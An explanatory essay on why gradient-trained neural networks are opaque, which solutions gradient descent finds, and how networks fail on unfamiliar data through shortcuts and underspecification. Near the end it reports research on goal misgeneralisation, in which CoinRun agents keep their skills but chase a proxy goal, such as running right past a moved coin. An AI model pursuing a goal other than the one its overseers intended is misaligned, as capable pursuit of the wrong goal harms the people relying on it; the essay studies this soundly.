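# Does gradient descent produce models we can understand and rely on?

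## What does gradient descent produce, and in what sense is it opaque?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Its designers choose the form of the function, and a training procedure then sets the numbers by comparing the network's outputs with examples of correct ones. Most current systems that recognise images, translate text or hold a conversation are neural networks trained by some version of gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every number a little in the direction that most reduces the error. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all of the numbers, but the engineers who trained a large network usually cannot explain why it gave one answer and not another, so researchers call it opaque.

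### Layers, weights and the update rule

The computation runs in layers. Each neuron, the basic unit of a layer, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The most common function, ReLU, keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

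A very small network shows the parts at work. Suppose there are two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and the correct output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Programmers call this task XOR. Two neurons, a and b, are enough for it:

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂), b = max(0, x₂ − x₁), output = a + b

For the input (1, 0), a is 1, b is 0 and the output is 1. For (1, 1), a, b and the output are all 0. The network has six weights, each 1 or −1, and a reader can see from them within a minute that it computes how far apart its two inputs are.

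Nobody writes the weights of a large network by hand. Training starts from random values and relies on a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. The update rule is then:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

Suppose a model has one weight, output = w × x, and one training example in which x is 2 and the correct output is 6. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)², and its gradient is 4 × (2w − 6). If w starts at 1, the model outputs 2, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6, which raises the output to 5.2 and lowers the loss to 0.64. A second step moves w to 2.92, close to the ideal value of 3. With a step size of 0.3, the first step would overshoot to 5.8,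 the second would swing back to −0.92, and the error would keep growing.

Training a large network applies the same procedure to all its weights at once. The textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* describes how back-propagation computes the gradient for every weight by applying the chain rule of calculus through the layers. Engineers usually compute each gradient on a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

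The loss is the only part of the rule that relates to the task. Gradient descent changes a weight to lower the error, regardless of what the weight comes to mean. In the one-weight model, a weight of 2.92 means that the output is a little under three times the input. The same value in the twentieth layer of a network with a billion weights has no such simple meaning, because its effect depends on what the earlier neurons respond to and what the later layers do with the result. For some inputs, the ReLU blocks its effect entirely. A person who checked every multiplication behind an answer would still not know why the network gave it.

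### One function, many inner workings

In general, we can't infer how a network computes its outputs from the outputs alone. The one-weight model shows why if we add a second weight after the first, so that output = w₂ × w₁ × x. Every pair of weights whose product is 3 gives the same outputs, so no test of the model's behaviour could tell the pairs apart. But the intermediate value, w₁ × x, differs. If w₁ and w₂ are 1 and 3, 6 and 0.5, or −1 and −3, then for x = 2 the intermediate value is 2, 12 or −2, respectively.

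If a function f consists of a step g₁ followed by a step g₂, written f = g₂∘g₁, both steps can be rewritten without changing f. This works with any invertible function h, meaning one that another function, h⁻¹, can exactly undo. Replacing g₁ with h∘g₁ and g₂ with g₂∘h⁻¹ gives g₂∘h⁻¹∘h∘g₁, which still equals f because h⁻¹ undoes h. Both steps have to change together. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) points out that feeding the rewritten activations into the old second step would generally alter the output. It compares the rewritten network to different source code for the same program.

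Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out fully for two-layer networks with no nonlinear step, where h can be any invertible matrix. Their example task was to link items to positions in a hierarchy. They found weights that solved it with the lowest possible error while the items' hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant, which had nothing to do with the hierarchy. They chose those weights deliberately, so the example shows that such a solution is possible but not whether training would reach it.

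A real network also has less freedom than the general argument suggests, because h has to fit inside the architecture. Rotating the activations of a ReLU layer, for example, changes the quantities the ReLU acts on. But we can always reorder the neurons of a layer (ten neurons allow 3,628,800 orders), or scale a neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down, without changing the function. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two neurons wide has a whole region of weight settings with no other freedom. For a network in that region, the function determines the weights up to reordering and scaling. This result limits the argument only for a fixed architecture, and determining the weights this way requires knowing the function on all inputs, which no tester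 does. Grillo and Montúfar also constructed a region where further redundancy remains even though no neuron can be removed without changing the function.

Most networks in use do have spare neurons, which restore much of the freedom. If we add a third neuron, max(0, x₁ + x₂), to the XOR network above and give it an outgoing weight of zero, the output stays the same for every input but the pattern of activations changes. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, added neurons in this way, and also copied and rescaled neurons, to build networks that compute exactly the same function. They then compared which inputs each network represents as similar, and found that these similarity patterns could be almost uncorrelated between the networks.

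A network's behaviour can still constrain its internals. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows that, under certain technical assumptions, the final layers of two models with identical behaviour differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. Braun and colleagues found that the solutions with the smallest weights all share the same pattern of similarities between inputs, and Theiss and colleagues give conditions under which something similar holds for nonlinear networks. The internals that training produces therefore depend heavily on implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to reach some of the solutions that fit the data and not others.

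### Fitting, generalising and being understood

A neural network can fit its training data, do well on new data, or work in a way that people can follow. It can have any one of these properties without the other two, but people discussing neural networks often fail to distinguish them.

In *NN Generalization*, a lecture at MIT, Isola (2024) describes a filing cabinet that stores every training example with its answer. The cabinet fits its data perfectly but can't provide an answer for a case it has not stored. One might add that it is also easy to understand. Isola also reproduces results from a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who trained an image classifier on labelled photographs and then trained it again with the labels shuffled at random. It fit the training images perfectly both times. On new images, it scored about 86 percent after training on the true labels and about 10 percent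 after training on the shuffled ones, the rate expected from guessing among ten categories.

"New data" may or may not come from the training distribution, which is the range and mix of inputs from which the training examples were drawn. In-distribution generalisation means doing well on new examples from that distribution, and out-of-distribution generalisation means doing well on inputs that differ in kind. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that classical learning theory assumes new data come from the training distribution, and that the label "out-of-distribution" does not specify what has changed.

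The XOR task makes the difference concrete. Here is a second network that solves it, with neurons c and d:

c = max(0, x₁ + x₂), d = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), output = c − 2d

This network agrees exactly with the first on the four training inputs, but it outputs 1 instead of 0 on (½, ½), and 0 instead of 2 on (2, 0). The training data give no reason to prefer either network. These weights were picked by hand, but gradient descent also finds solutions that differ in this way. Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR from random starting points and got six distinct solutions, in two families that compute different functions.

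Theory can offer some limited guarantees when the distribution shifts. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves one that holds as long as nothing common in the new setting was almost absent from training. For example, if a type of input makes up a tenth of the cases in use and a hundredth of the training data, serious errors on it would have shown up in training. The guarantee doesn't apply when the new inputs never occurred in training, which the paper acknowledges is true of most of the cases people care about in practice.

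Good test results may not indicate that a network's interior is readable. Braun and colleagues found that in two-layer linear networks, neither low error on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs forced the hidden activations to reflect the structure of the task, but robustness to noise in the weights did. Their simulations with nonlinear networks gave similar results, although all of these models were small.

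### What philosophers mean by opacity

The philosophical discussion of opacity began with computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. He thinks simulations qualify because no human can examine and justify every step of the computation. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, observes that accounts in this tradition typically attribute opacity to a limitation of the person, such as a lack of technical skill.

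A trained network easily meets Humphreys's definition, maybe too easily. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that it is unclear what counts as "epistemically relevant elements". A scientist may well know every element if a computation is divided into a few large stages. Single additions are far too numerous to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart also discusses a revised definition by Durán and Formanek, on which a process is opaque if nobody can check its correctness by hand. That seems to miss what is troubling about neural networks, since nobody doubts that the multiplications are correct. Beisbart comes closer by proposing that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Treating opacity as a matter of degree also lets us compare the six-weight XOR network and a billion-weight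 language model on one scale.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person would have to know. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of a particular run, including the hardware and the data. One of Creel's examples is a balloon-borne telescope whose stored bits flip when cosmic rays strike them, a fault that studying the code would not reveal.

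Creel argues that a person can have any of the three without the others. On this point she disagrees with Humphreys, who thought that slowing a computation down until a human could examine each step would in principle make it transparent. Examining a long program this way could take more than a lifetime, and even a complete trace might not show how the steps combine to produce the result. Neural networks support her view. Given the weights and an input image, a person could in principle follow every neuron's response through to the final classification, at least in a smaller network, and still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. The engineers lack functional transparency about the algorithm the network learned, even though they know the learning algorithm that produced it.

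Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, asks which property of neural networks makes them opaque. He distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A model is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does, and training-opaque if they cannot say how the training data led to its particular weights. To test a property, he adds it to a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a small decision tree (a short series of if-then questions), and checks whether the model becomes opaque.

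Søgaard attributes inference-opacity to a model's number of parameters, since no reader can follow even a decision tree if it has millions of nested questions. Nonlinearity doesn't make a model opaque, because small decision trees are nonlinear and still readable, and a ReLU is no harder to understand than a tax threshold. Continuous values and hidden variables with no obvious real-world counterpart don't make a model opaque either.

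He derives training-opacity from incremental learning, in which a model learns from small batches and their order affects the result. Suppose the one-weight model starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.25 and trains once on each of two conflicting examples, both with x = 1, one with the answer 2 and one with the answer 4. If the example with answer 2 comes first, w ends at 2.5; if it comes second, w ends at 2. When training uses millions of batches and engineers have not recorded their order, as is often the case, nobody can reconstruct why a weight has the value it has, even in a network with only two weights.

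Søgaard suggests, as a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque, though he does not claim to have proved that size is the only source of inference-opacity. Whether the hypothesis is right depends on what counts as saying why a model produces its output. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation of their behaviour. They found that several parts of a network could each reproduce what the whole did, and that several algorithms matched its internal causes and effects equally well. A person could therefore follow every step in such a network and still have no single answer as to which algorithm it runs.

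## Which of the solutions that fit the data does gradient descent find?

A large network can usually fit its training data perfectly in a huge number of ways, many of which would do badly on new data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reported the shuffled-label experiment described above, in which one network fit real and meaningless labels equally well but generalised only from the real ones. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a network learned 95 percent of the random labels. Other networks fit images of pure noise. Regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages complicated solutions, explained little of the networks' ability to generalise from real labels. One network trained on real labels scored 89 percent on new images with two such techniques and 86 percent with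 neither.

These results are a problem for statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of generalisation. Its guarantees depend on capacity, which measures how flexibly a class of models can fit arbitrary data. If capacity is low and there are enough examples, training error is probably close to the error on new data for every model in the class. Capacity is too high here, even if we count only the models that training can reach. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that a simple class could not have fit the random labels. The theorems remain true, but their conditions do not hold here, so something else has to explain why training reaches a good solution when one exists.

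### The solution closest to the starting point

The simplest known implicit bias appears in linear models. Take a model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and a single training example, the input (1, 2) with correct output 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly. The gradient of the squared error is

2 × (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2)

Everything before the final bracket is a single number, so each update adds some multiple of (1, 2) to the weights. If training starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.05, the weights move to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and the error halves with each update. The weights always stay on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), and the only point on that line that fits the data is (1, 2).

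This is also the shortest weight vector (the one with the smallest norm) that fits the data. Every solution has the form (1 + 2s, 2 − s), with squared length 5 + 5s², which is smallest when s is 0. The loss contains no term for length, so gradient descent reaches the shortest solution entirely because of the update rule and the starting point.

If training starts at (3, 0) instead, the weights move along (3 + t, 2t) and end at (3.4, 0.8), the fitting solution closest to (3, 0). The two trained models agree on the training example, but for the input (2, −1) the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 6. The second model output 6 before training too, and no update could change this output because (2, −1) is perpendicular to the only training input.

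The argument works for any number of examples. Each step adds multiples of training inputs, so weights that start at zero always remain a weighted sum of those inputs. Zhang and colleagues show that only one such sum fits all the labels, and it is the minimum-norm solution. They computed this solution directly for a richer version of the linear model on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and got a test error of 1.2 percent. When they preprocessed the images, the error fell to 0.6 percent, but the norm rose from about 220 to 390. Minimising the norm therefore selects one solution for a given representation of the data, but we can't tell from the norm which representation will generalise better.

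### The widest margin

Classification needs a different argument because its usual loss never reaches zero. The loss keeps falling as the model assigns higher probability to the right answers, so the weights keep growing and never converge to a final solution. Their direction can still converge, and in a linear classifier the direction alone determines which class each input gets.

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when a flat boundary can separate the two classes, the direction of the weights converges to the maximum-margin solution. This is the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the margin's role here to that of the minimum norm in regression, because each identifies one solution among infinitely many that make no training errors.

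The proof depends on how fast the loss shrinks for examples that the model already gets right. Suppose two examples lie at distances 1 and 3 from the boundary, and the loss on each is e^(−weight length × distance). When the weights have length 1, the nearer example affects the gradient about 7 times as strongly as the farther one. When they have length 10, the ratio is about 485 million. Eventually only the nearest examples move the boundary, and a boundary built from these examples alone satisfies the conditions for the maximum margin.

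Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction very slowly. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the remaining distance to that direction shrinks only like 1/log t. Halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why further training can help long after the model has stopped making mistakes on the training data. However, the model can still generalise well after a finite number of steps. *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (2020) bounds the error at every step, and this bound falls as the number of steps and examples increases, provided that a clear margin separates the classes in the underlying distribution.

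The result also depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, a popular method that adjusts the step size for each weight, has a different implicit bias. The theory is weaker for deep networks. Lyu and Li extended it to networks in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor, but proved only that training approaches a point that meets certain necessary conditions for a maximum margin. Their experiments are encouraging because margins in image networks kept growing after the networks had fit the training set, as *Position* (2026) reports.

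### What the training examples have in common

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, study the course of training, whereas norms and margins describe the solution it reaches. Each update uses the average of the gradients of the individual examples. If many of these gradients would change a weight in the same direction, they add up. If they point in different directions, the average stays small or they cancel. Training therefore makes its largest changes where they reduce the loss on many examples at once. Chatterjee and Zielinski call this agreement between gradients coherence.

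They illustrate this with a linear model that has six inputs and four training examples. Each example has a private input, which is nonzero only for that example, and the sixth input is nonzero for all of them. The correct answer is 1 or −1, matching the sign of the nonzero inputs. A model could memorise these data by giving each private input a weight of 1 and the shared input a weight of 0. Gradient descent from zero instead ends with 0.2 on each of the four private inputs and 0.8 on the shared one, because the gradient for the shared weight is always four times as large as for any of those private weights. On a fifth example, whose private input was zero throughout training and whose correct answer is −1, this model outputs −0.8, while the memorising model outputs 0. If we remove the shared input from the data, gradient descent memorises, because only the private inputs are left.

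In this example the coherent solution is also the minimum-norm solution, so the two accounts predict the same solution. Coherence adds a reason to expect generalisation. If we drop one of the four examples and train again, the shared weight changes only from 0.8 to 0.75, and the model still gets the sign of the dropped example right. A model that depends so little on any single example tends to do well on new ones.

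Chatterjee and Zielinski found that their measure of coherence differed greatly between real and random data in several image networks, and that suppressing gradient directions supported by only a few examples reduced memorisation. Their account explains why the same procedure memorises one dataset and generalises from another, which a fixed property of the network could not explain. But it doesn't guarantee that the pattern the examples share is the one people had in mind, and a network that relies on a simple but irrelevant pattern can fail when the inputs change.

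### Predictions as sums over the training data

Pedro Domingos derived a formula in 2020 that traces a model's output on any input back to its training examples. A small change to the weights moves the output at x by an amount that depends on the gradient of that output. The change itself is a sum of contributions from the training examples, each of which depends on the gradient of the output at that example. Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole of training gives

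output after = output before − (1/N) Σₙ ∫ K(x, xₙ) × ℓ′ₙ dt

Here N is the number of training examples, and ℓ′ₙ is the rate at which the loss on example n changes as the model's output on it increases. The kernel K(x, xₙ) is the dot product of the output's gradients at x and xₙ with respect to the weights. It measures how much a weight change that reduces the loss on xₙ also moves the output at x. In the linear model above, K is the dot product of the inputs. It is zero for (2, −1) and (1, 2), which is why training on one could not change the output at the other.

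Domingos assumed infinitely small steps on the full dataset. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, proved similar formulas for the expected output under SGD and Adam with steps of ordinary size, although their assumptions exclude ReLU networks. They see the trained network as a kind of memory that predicts by combining information from the training examples most similar to the new input. Two images can be similar in this sense even if their pixels differ greatly.

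How much this explains depends on whether the kernel changes. In certain networks of infinite width, the kernel stays fixed throughout training, so researchers can compute it in advance and predict the result, much as in the linear case. In finite networks, it changes as the network learns. Guo and colleagues point out that the best real networks outperform fixed kernels by wide margins, so the change seems to matter a great deal. We can compute a real network's kernel only by following the training run, so the formula can explain a prediction afterwards but can't forecast it.

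### Smooth, simple and compressible functions

With a fixed kernel we can also see why training favours smooth functions. Any function the model might learn splits into components, and gradient descent reduces the error in each component at its own rate. If each step cuts the error by 50 percent in one component and by 0.5 percent in another, then after ten steps about 0.1 percent of the error remains in the first and 95 percent in the second. For the kernels that researchers usually study, the error shrinks fastest in the components that vary slowly across the inputs, a tendency known as spectral bias. The final solution also favours these components, because rapidly varying ones need larger weights and the minimum-norm solution uses as little of them as the data allow.

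Ordinary networks behave in a broadly similar way. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarises experiments in which networks learned simple or slowly varying patterns before they memorised noise. It also describes a bias towards simplicity that exists before training. A network with randomly drawn weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one, because a great many weight settings produce the same simple functions.

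Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a flexible model with a mild preference for simplicity is enough to explain the shuffled-label results. One of his examples is a 150th-degree polynomial with larger penalties on higher powers. It can fit pure noise exactly but still fits simple data with a simple curve. A Gaussian process, a method much older than modern deep learning, also reproduces the results of Zhang and colleagues on partly random labels.

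Wilson's formal case rests on a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

error on new data ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

P is the prior probability assigned to this model before seeing the data, and n is the number of training examples. A common choice gives shorter descriptions a higher probability, so a model we can compress to C bits gets a P of roughly 2 to the power −C. Neither the number of weights in the network nor its ability to fit noise appears in the bound, but the model must still be very compressible. With 50,000 examples and δ at 0.05, the second term falls to 10 percentage points only if the model compresses to about 1,400 bits, or 175 bytes. Related PAC-Bayes bounds can need fewer bits, and Wilson cites one that capped the error of a network with millions of weights at 16.6 percent on a ten-category image task.

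Sterkenburg and colleagues seem to contradict him. They say they know of no theorem linking the simplicity of an individual model to good generalisation, and that calling a model simple makes an unproven assumption sound like a familiar principle. Description length depends on the language used, so a function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. Counting parameters isn't a reliable measure of simplicity either, because the curves sin(αx) have a single parameter, α, yet as a class they have infinite capacity.

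One can accept both positions. Wilson's bound is a theorem, but it holds for any P chosen in advance, including one that favours bizarre functions. The proof needs P to have favoured the trained model, whether or not anyone would call that model simple. Experiments show that ordinary compression methods work well on networks trained on real data, and the bound takes this finding as an input. Wilson is therefore right that decades-old theory allows a model to fit its data perfectly and still generalise well. The bound doesn't explain why training produces compressible networks, and he describes the stronger compression bias of larger models as an open question.

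### Would random guessing do as well?

Part of Wilson's answer is that gradient descent may contribute little to generalisation. According to the volume hypothesis, which Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022, the weight settings that fit the data and generalise fill a far larger volume than those that fit but don't generalise. Almost any method that fits the data would then find a solution that generalises. The obvious test is Guess & Check, which redraws all the weights at random until the network fits the training data.

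Experiments have given conflicting answers. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared random and trained networks on very small training sets. Wider networks generalised better, which they attributed to SGD rather than the architecture. But *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026) found that typical solutions that fit the data generally did better than those SGD reached, especially in narrower networks.

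Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, settled the question mathematically for a simplified problem. The task is to recover a hidden matrix, or table of numbers, from fewer measurements than it has entries. This is possible because the matrix has low rank, meaning its rows are combinations of a few basic patterns. The model is a product of several weight matrices, optionally with a nonlinear function between them, much like a network with several layers.

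They proved that Guess & Check gets worse as the layers get wider, and that in the limit it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. This is because the entries of a product of very wide random matrices behave like independent random numbers, so a draw that matches the measurements gives no information about anything unmeasured. In a two-layer version of this problem, gradient descent from a small random start provably recovers the matrix, whatever the width. To their knowledge, this was the first proof that gradient descent can be necessary for good generalisation.

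Depth has the opposite effect. When we multiply many random matrices, one direction usually dominates, so the product is close to rank one. If the hidden matrix also has rank one, a random draw that matches the measurements is probably close to it. Alexander and colleagues proved that the chance of a bad result shrinks at least as fast as 1/depth. In small experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, Guess & Check improved with depth and got worse with width, as the theorems predict.

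The width theorem excludes ReLU and keeps the required closeness of fit fixed as the width grows, so Guess & Check might still generalize under a stricter requirement. The depth theorem covers only linear layers and a rank-one target matrix, a structure that products of many random matrices already tend towards. I would not expect depth to help in the same way if the target matrix had a high rank.

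Pakman and colleagues suspected that the experiments disagreed because they used different amounts of data. Real guessing is hopeless with hundreds of examples in ten categories, so they estimated its result with a method from physics, a random walk that steers away from accuracy levels it has already visited often and so can count rare solutions. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each restricted to 1 or −1. For the smallest one, the accuracy on new MNIST digits was:

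| Training examples | Typical random solution | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The other networks, and a second dataset of clothing images, showed the same general decline, with some exceptions. At 600 examples, gradient descent was still ahead in every case, by 5 to 14 points. The gradient descent runs used the full dataset at every step and scored higher on average than SGD with small batches in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so the advantage did not come from the randomness of the batches.

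It seems likely that architecture and gradient descent both contribute, and that the architecture's share grows with the amount of data. Whether gradient descent's advantage disappears at the scale of modern systems is unknown, since 600 examples and two-valued weights are far from current practice.

### What the theorems describe

Nearly all of these results, including the bounds that Wilson uses, concern new data from the training distribution. They describe the function a network computes, or summary quantities such as the length of its weight vector, neither of which shows whether a person could follow the computation. A compressed file, for example, is short, but nobody can read it. Braun and colleagues' result on the smallest-weight solutions of two-layer linear networks comes closest to being an exception. A bias towards small weights would determine which inputs such a network treats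 as similar, but we would still not know how the network uses them.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) see a theory emerging, though they accept that no unified framework yet explains why or how networks learn. This theory would predict averages and other coarse statistics of training, as physics does for large collections of particles. They leave the detailed study of individual networks to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology. Sterkenburg and colleagues use Søgaard's two kinds of opacity to make a similar distinction. In their view, explaining generalisation mainly helps us understand how training led to a model, and helps less with understanding what the finished model has learned.

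## How do trained networks behave on data unlike their training data?

A network can fail on unfamiliar inputs even though its training worked as it should. This often happens because two properties of the inputs always occur together in the training data but occur separately when people use the model.

Suppose we train a linear model to tell cows from camels, and every training photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. The model receives two numbers, s for the animal's shape and b for the background. A cow on grass has s = 1 and b = 3, and a camel on sand has s = −1 and b = −3. (The background gets larger numbers because it fills more of the picture.) The correct output is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. If the output is w₁s + w₂b, the squared error is the same for every photograph:

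(w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)²

With the weights (1, 0), the model uses only the shape, and with (0, ⅓) it uses only the background. Both models have zero loss and would also get a perfect score on new photographs from the training distribution. But a cow on sand has s = 1 and b = −3, so the shape model outputs 1 and the background model outputs −1, the answer for a camel.

Gradient descent from zero ends much closer to the background model. The weights move in the direction of the training input, as in the earlier linear examples, and stop at (0.1, 0.3). For a cow on grass, the background then contributes 0.9 to the output and the shape only 0.1, so the output for a cow on sand is −0.8. A single photograph of a cow on sand in the training data would add the condition w₁ − 3w₂ = 1, and only the shape model meets both conditions, but gradient descent would take a long time to reach it if such photographs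 were rare.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on new data from the training distribution but fails on data of a different kind. To show how a shortcut arises, the researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with this layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned to go by location. A person would probably have gone by shape, but shape, location and the number of white pixels each separated the stars from the moons in the training pictures, so nothing in the data favoured shape.

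Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned the shortcut of recognising the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others, so this was enough for fairly good predictions.

In the cow example, the shape still slightly influenced the output. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that a network can ignore the more complex cue entirely. They joined each handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car and each handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify the pairs perfectly. Randomly replacing the photographs had essentially no effect on their outputs, but replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.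 One of these networks scored 95.4 percent when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs weren't too difficult to learn from.

Shah and colleagues also built artificial datasets in which they measured a cue's complexity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that cue. A network given one simple cue and 249 complex ones ignored the complex ones. In another test, the simple cue allowed only 95 percent accuracy, while each complex cue allowed 100 percent. The networks still relied on the simple cue and scored about 95 percent, so the bias towards simplicity lowered accuracy even on new data of the same kind as the training data. These datasets are extreme by design, and natural images seldom contain one cue so much simpler than the rest. Still, the results show that the maximum-margin result for linear classifiers doesn't carry over to networks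 in general, because a boundary using all the cues would have had a much wider margin.

### Equal scores, different failures

If the training data alone determined which cues a network uses, networks trained in the same way should fail in the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They tested each copy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on digitally damaged versions of those photographs, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger model first trained on a much bigger image collection. The table gives the average accuracy, with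 the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was also a poor predictor of its score on damaged images. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on data from the training distribution but behave differently on other data.

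When a task is underspecified, a better rule would score just as well as a shortcut, and whether training finds the better rule depends on chance. In other cases, the shortcut improves the score. For example, doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, and a classifier that uses the ink will beat one that doesn't as long as the marks are there.

Medical models that perform similarly on familiar data can also differ on new data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera not used in the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on this camera than on the standard test set. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable confidence estimates for the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their estimates clearly differed for the new one. A hospital that compared these two copies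 on the familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either.

Later and larger models can do far better. BiT was twice as accurate as ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, although only about ten points more accurate on ordinary photographs. Two copies of ResNet-50 classified about half of the ObjectNet images differently, compared with a quarter for BiT. But BiT had both more weights and more data, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Its copies still varied several times as much on some damaged images as on ordinary ones.

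### Keeping the skill but not the goal

In reinforcement learning, a network (usually called an agent) chooses actions, and training adjusts its weights to increase a numerical reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents in CoinRun, a video game where the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

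Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays competent in the new setting but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward, in this case one for moving right. A test that measured only whether the agent could get through a level would not reveal the problem. They think such failures may be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent can do more damage in pursuit of the wrong goal.

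Agents also failed in similar ways when they had no fixed location to rely on. An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. In another game, agents received a reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

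In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the target's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on its location. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned the right goal by continuing to train on the altered levels without any reward. The same paper also shows that raw scores can be misleading. An agent that could not see the coin still ran into it 55.5 percent of the time, and an ordinary trained agent reached it less than four percentage points more often.

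### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

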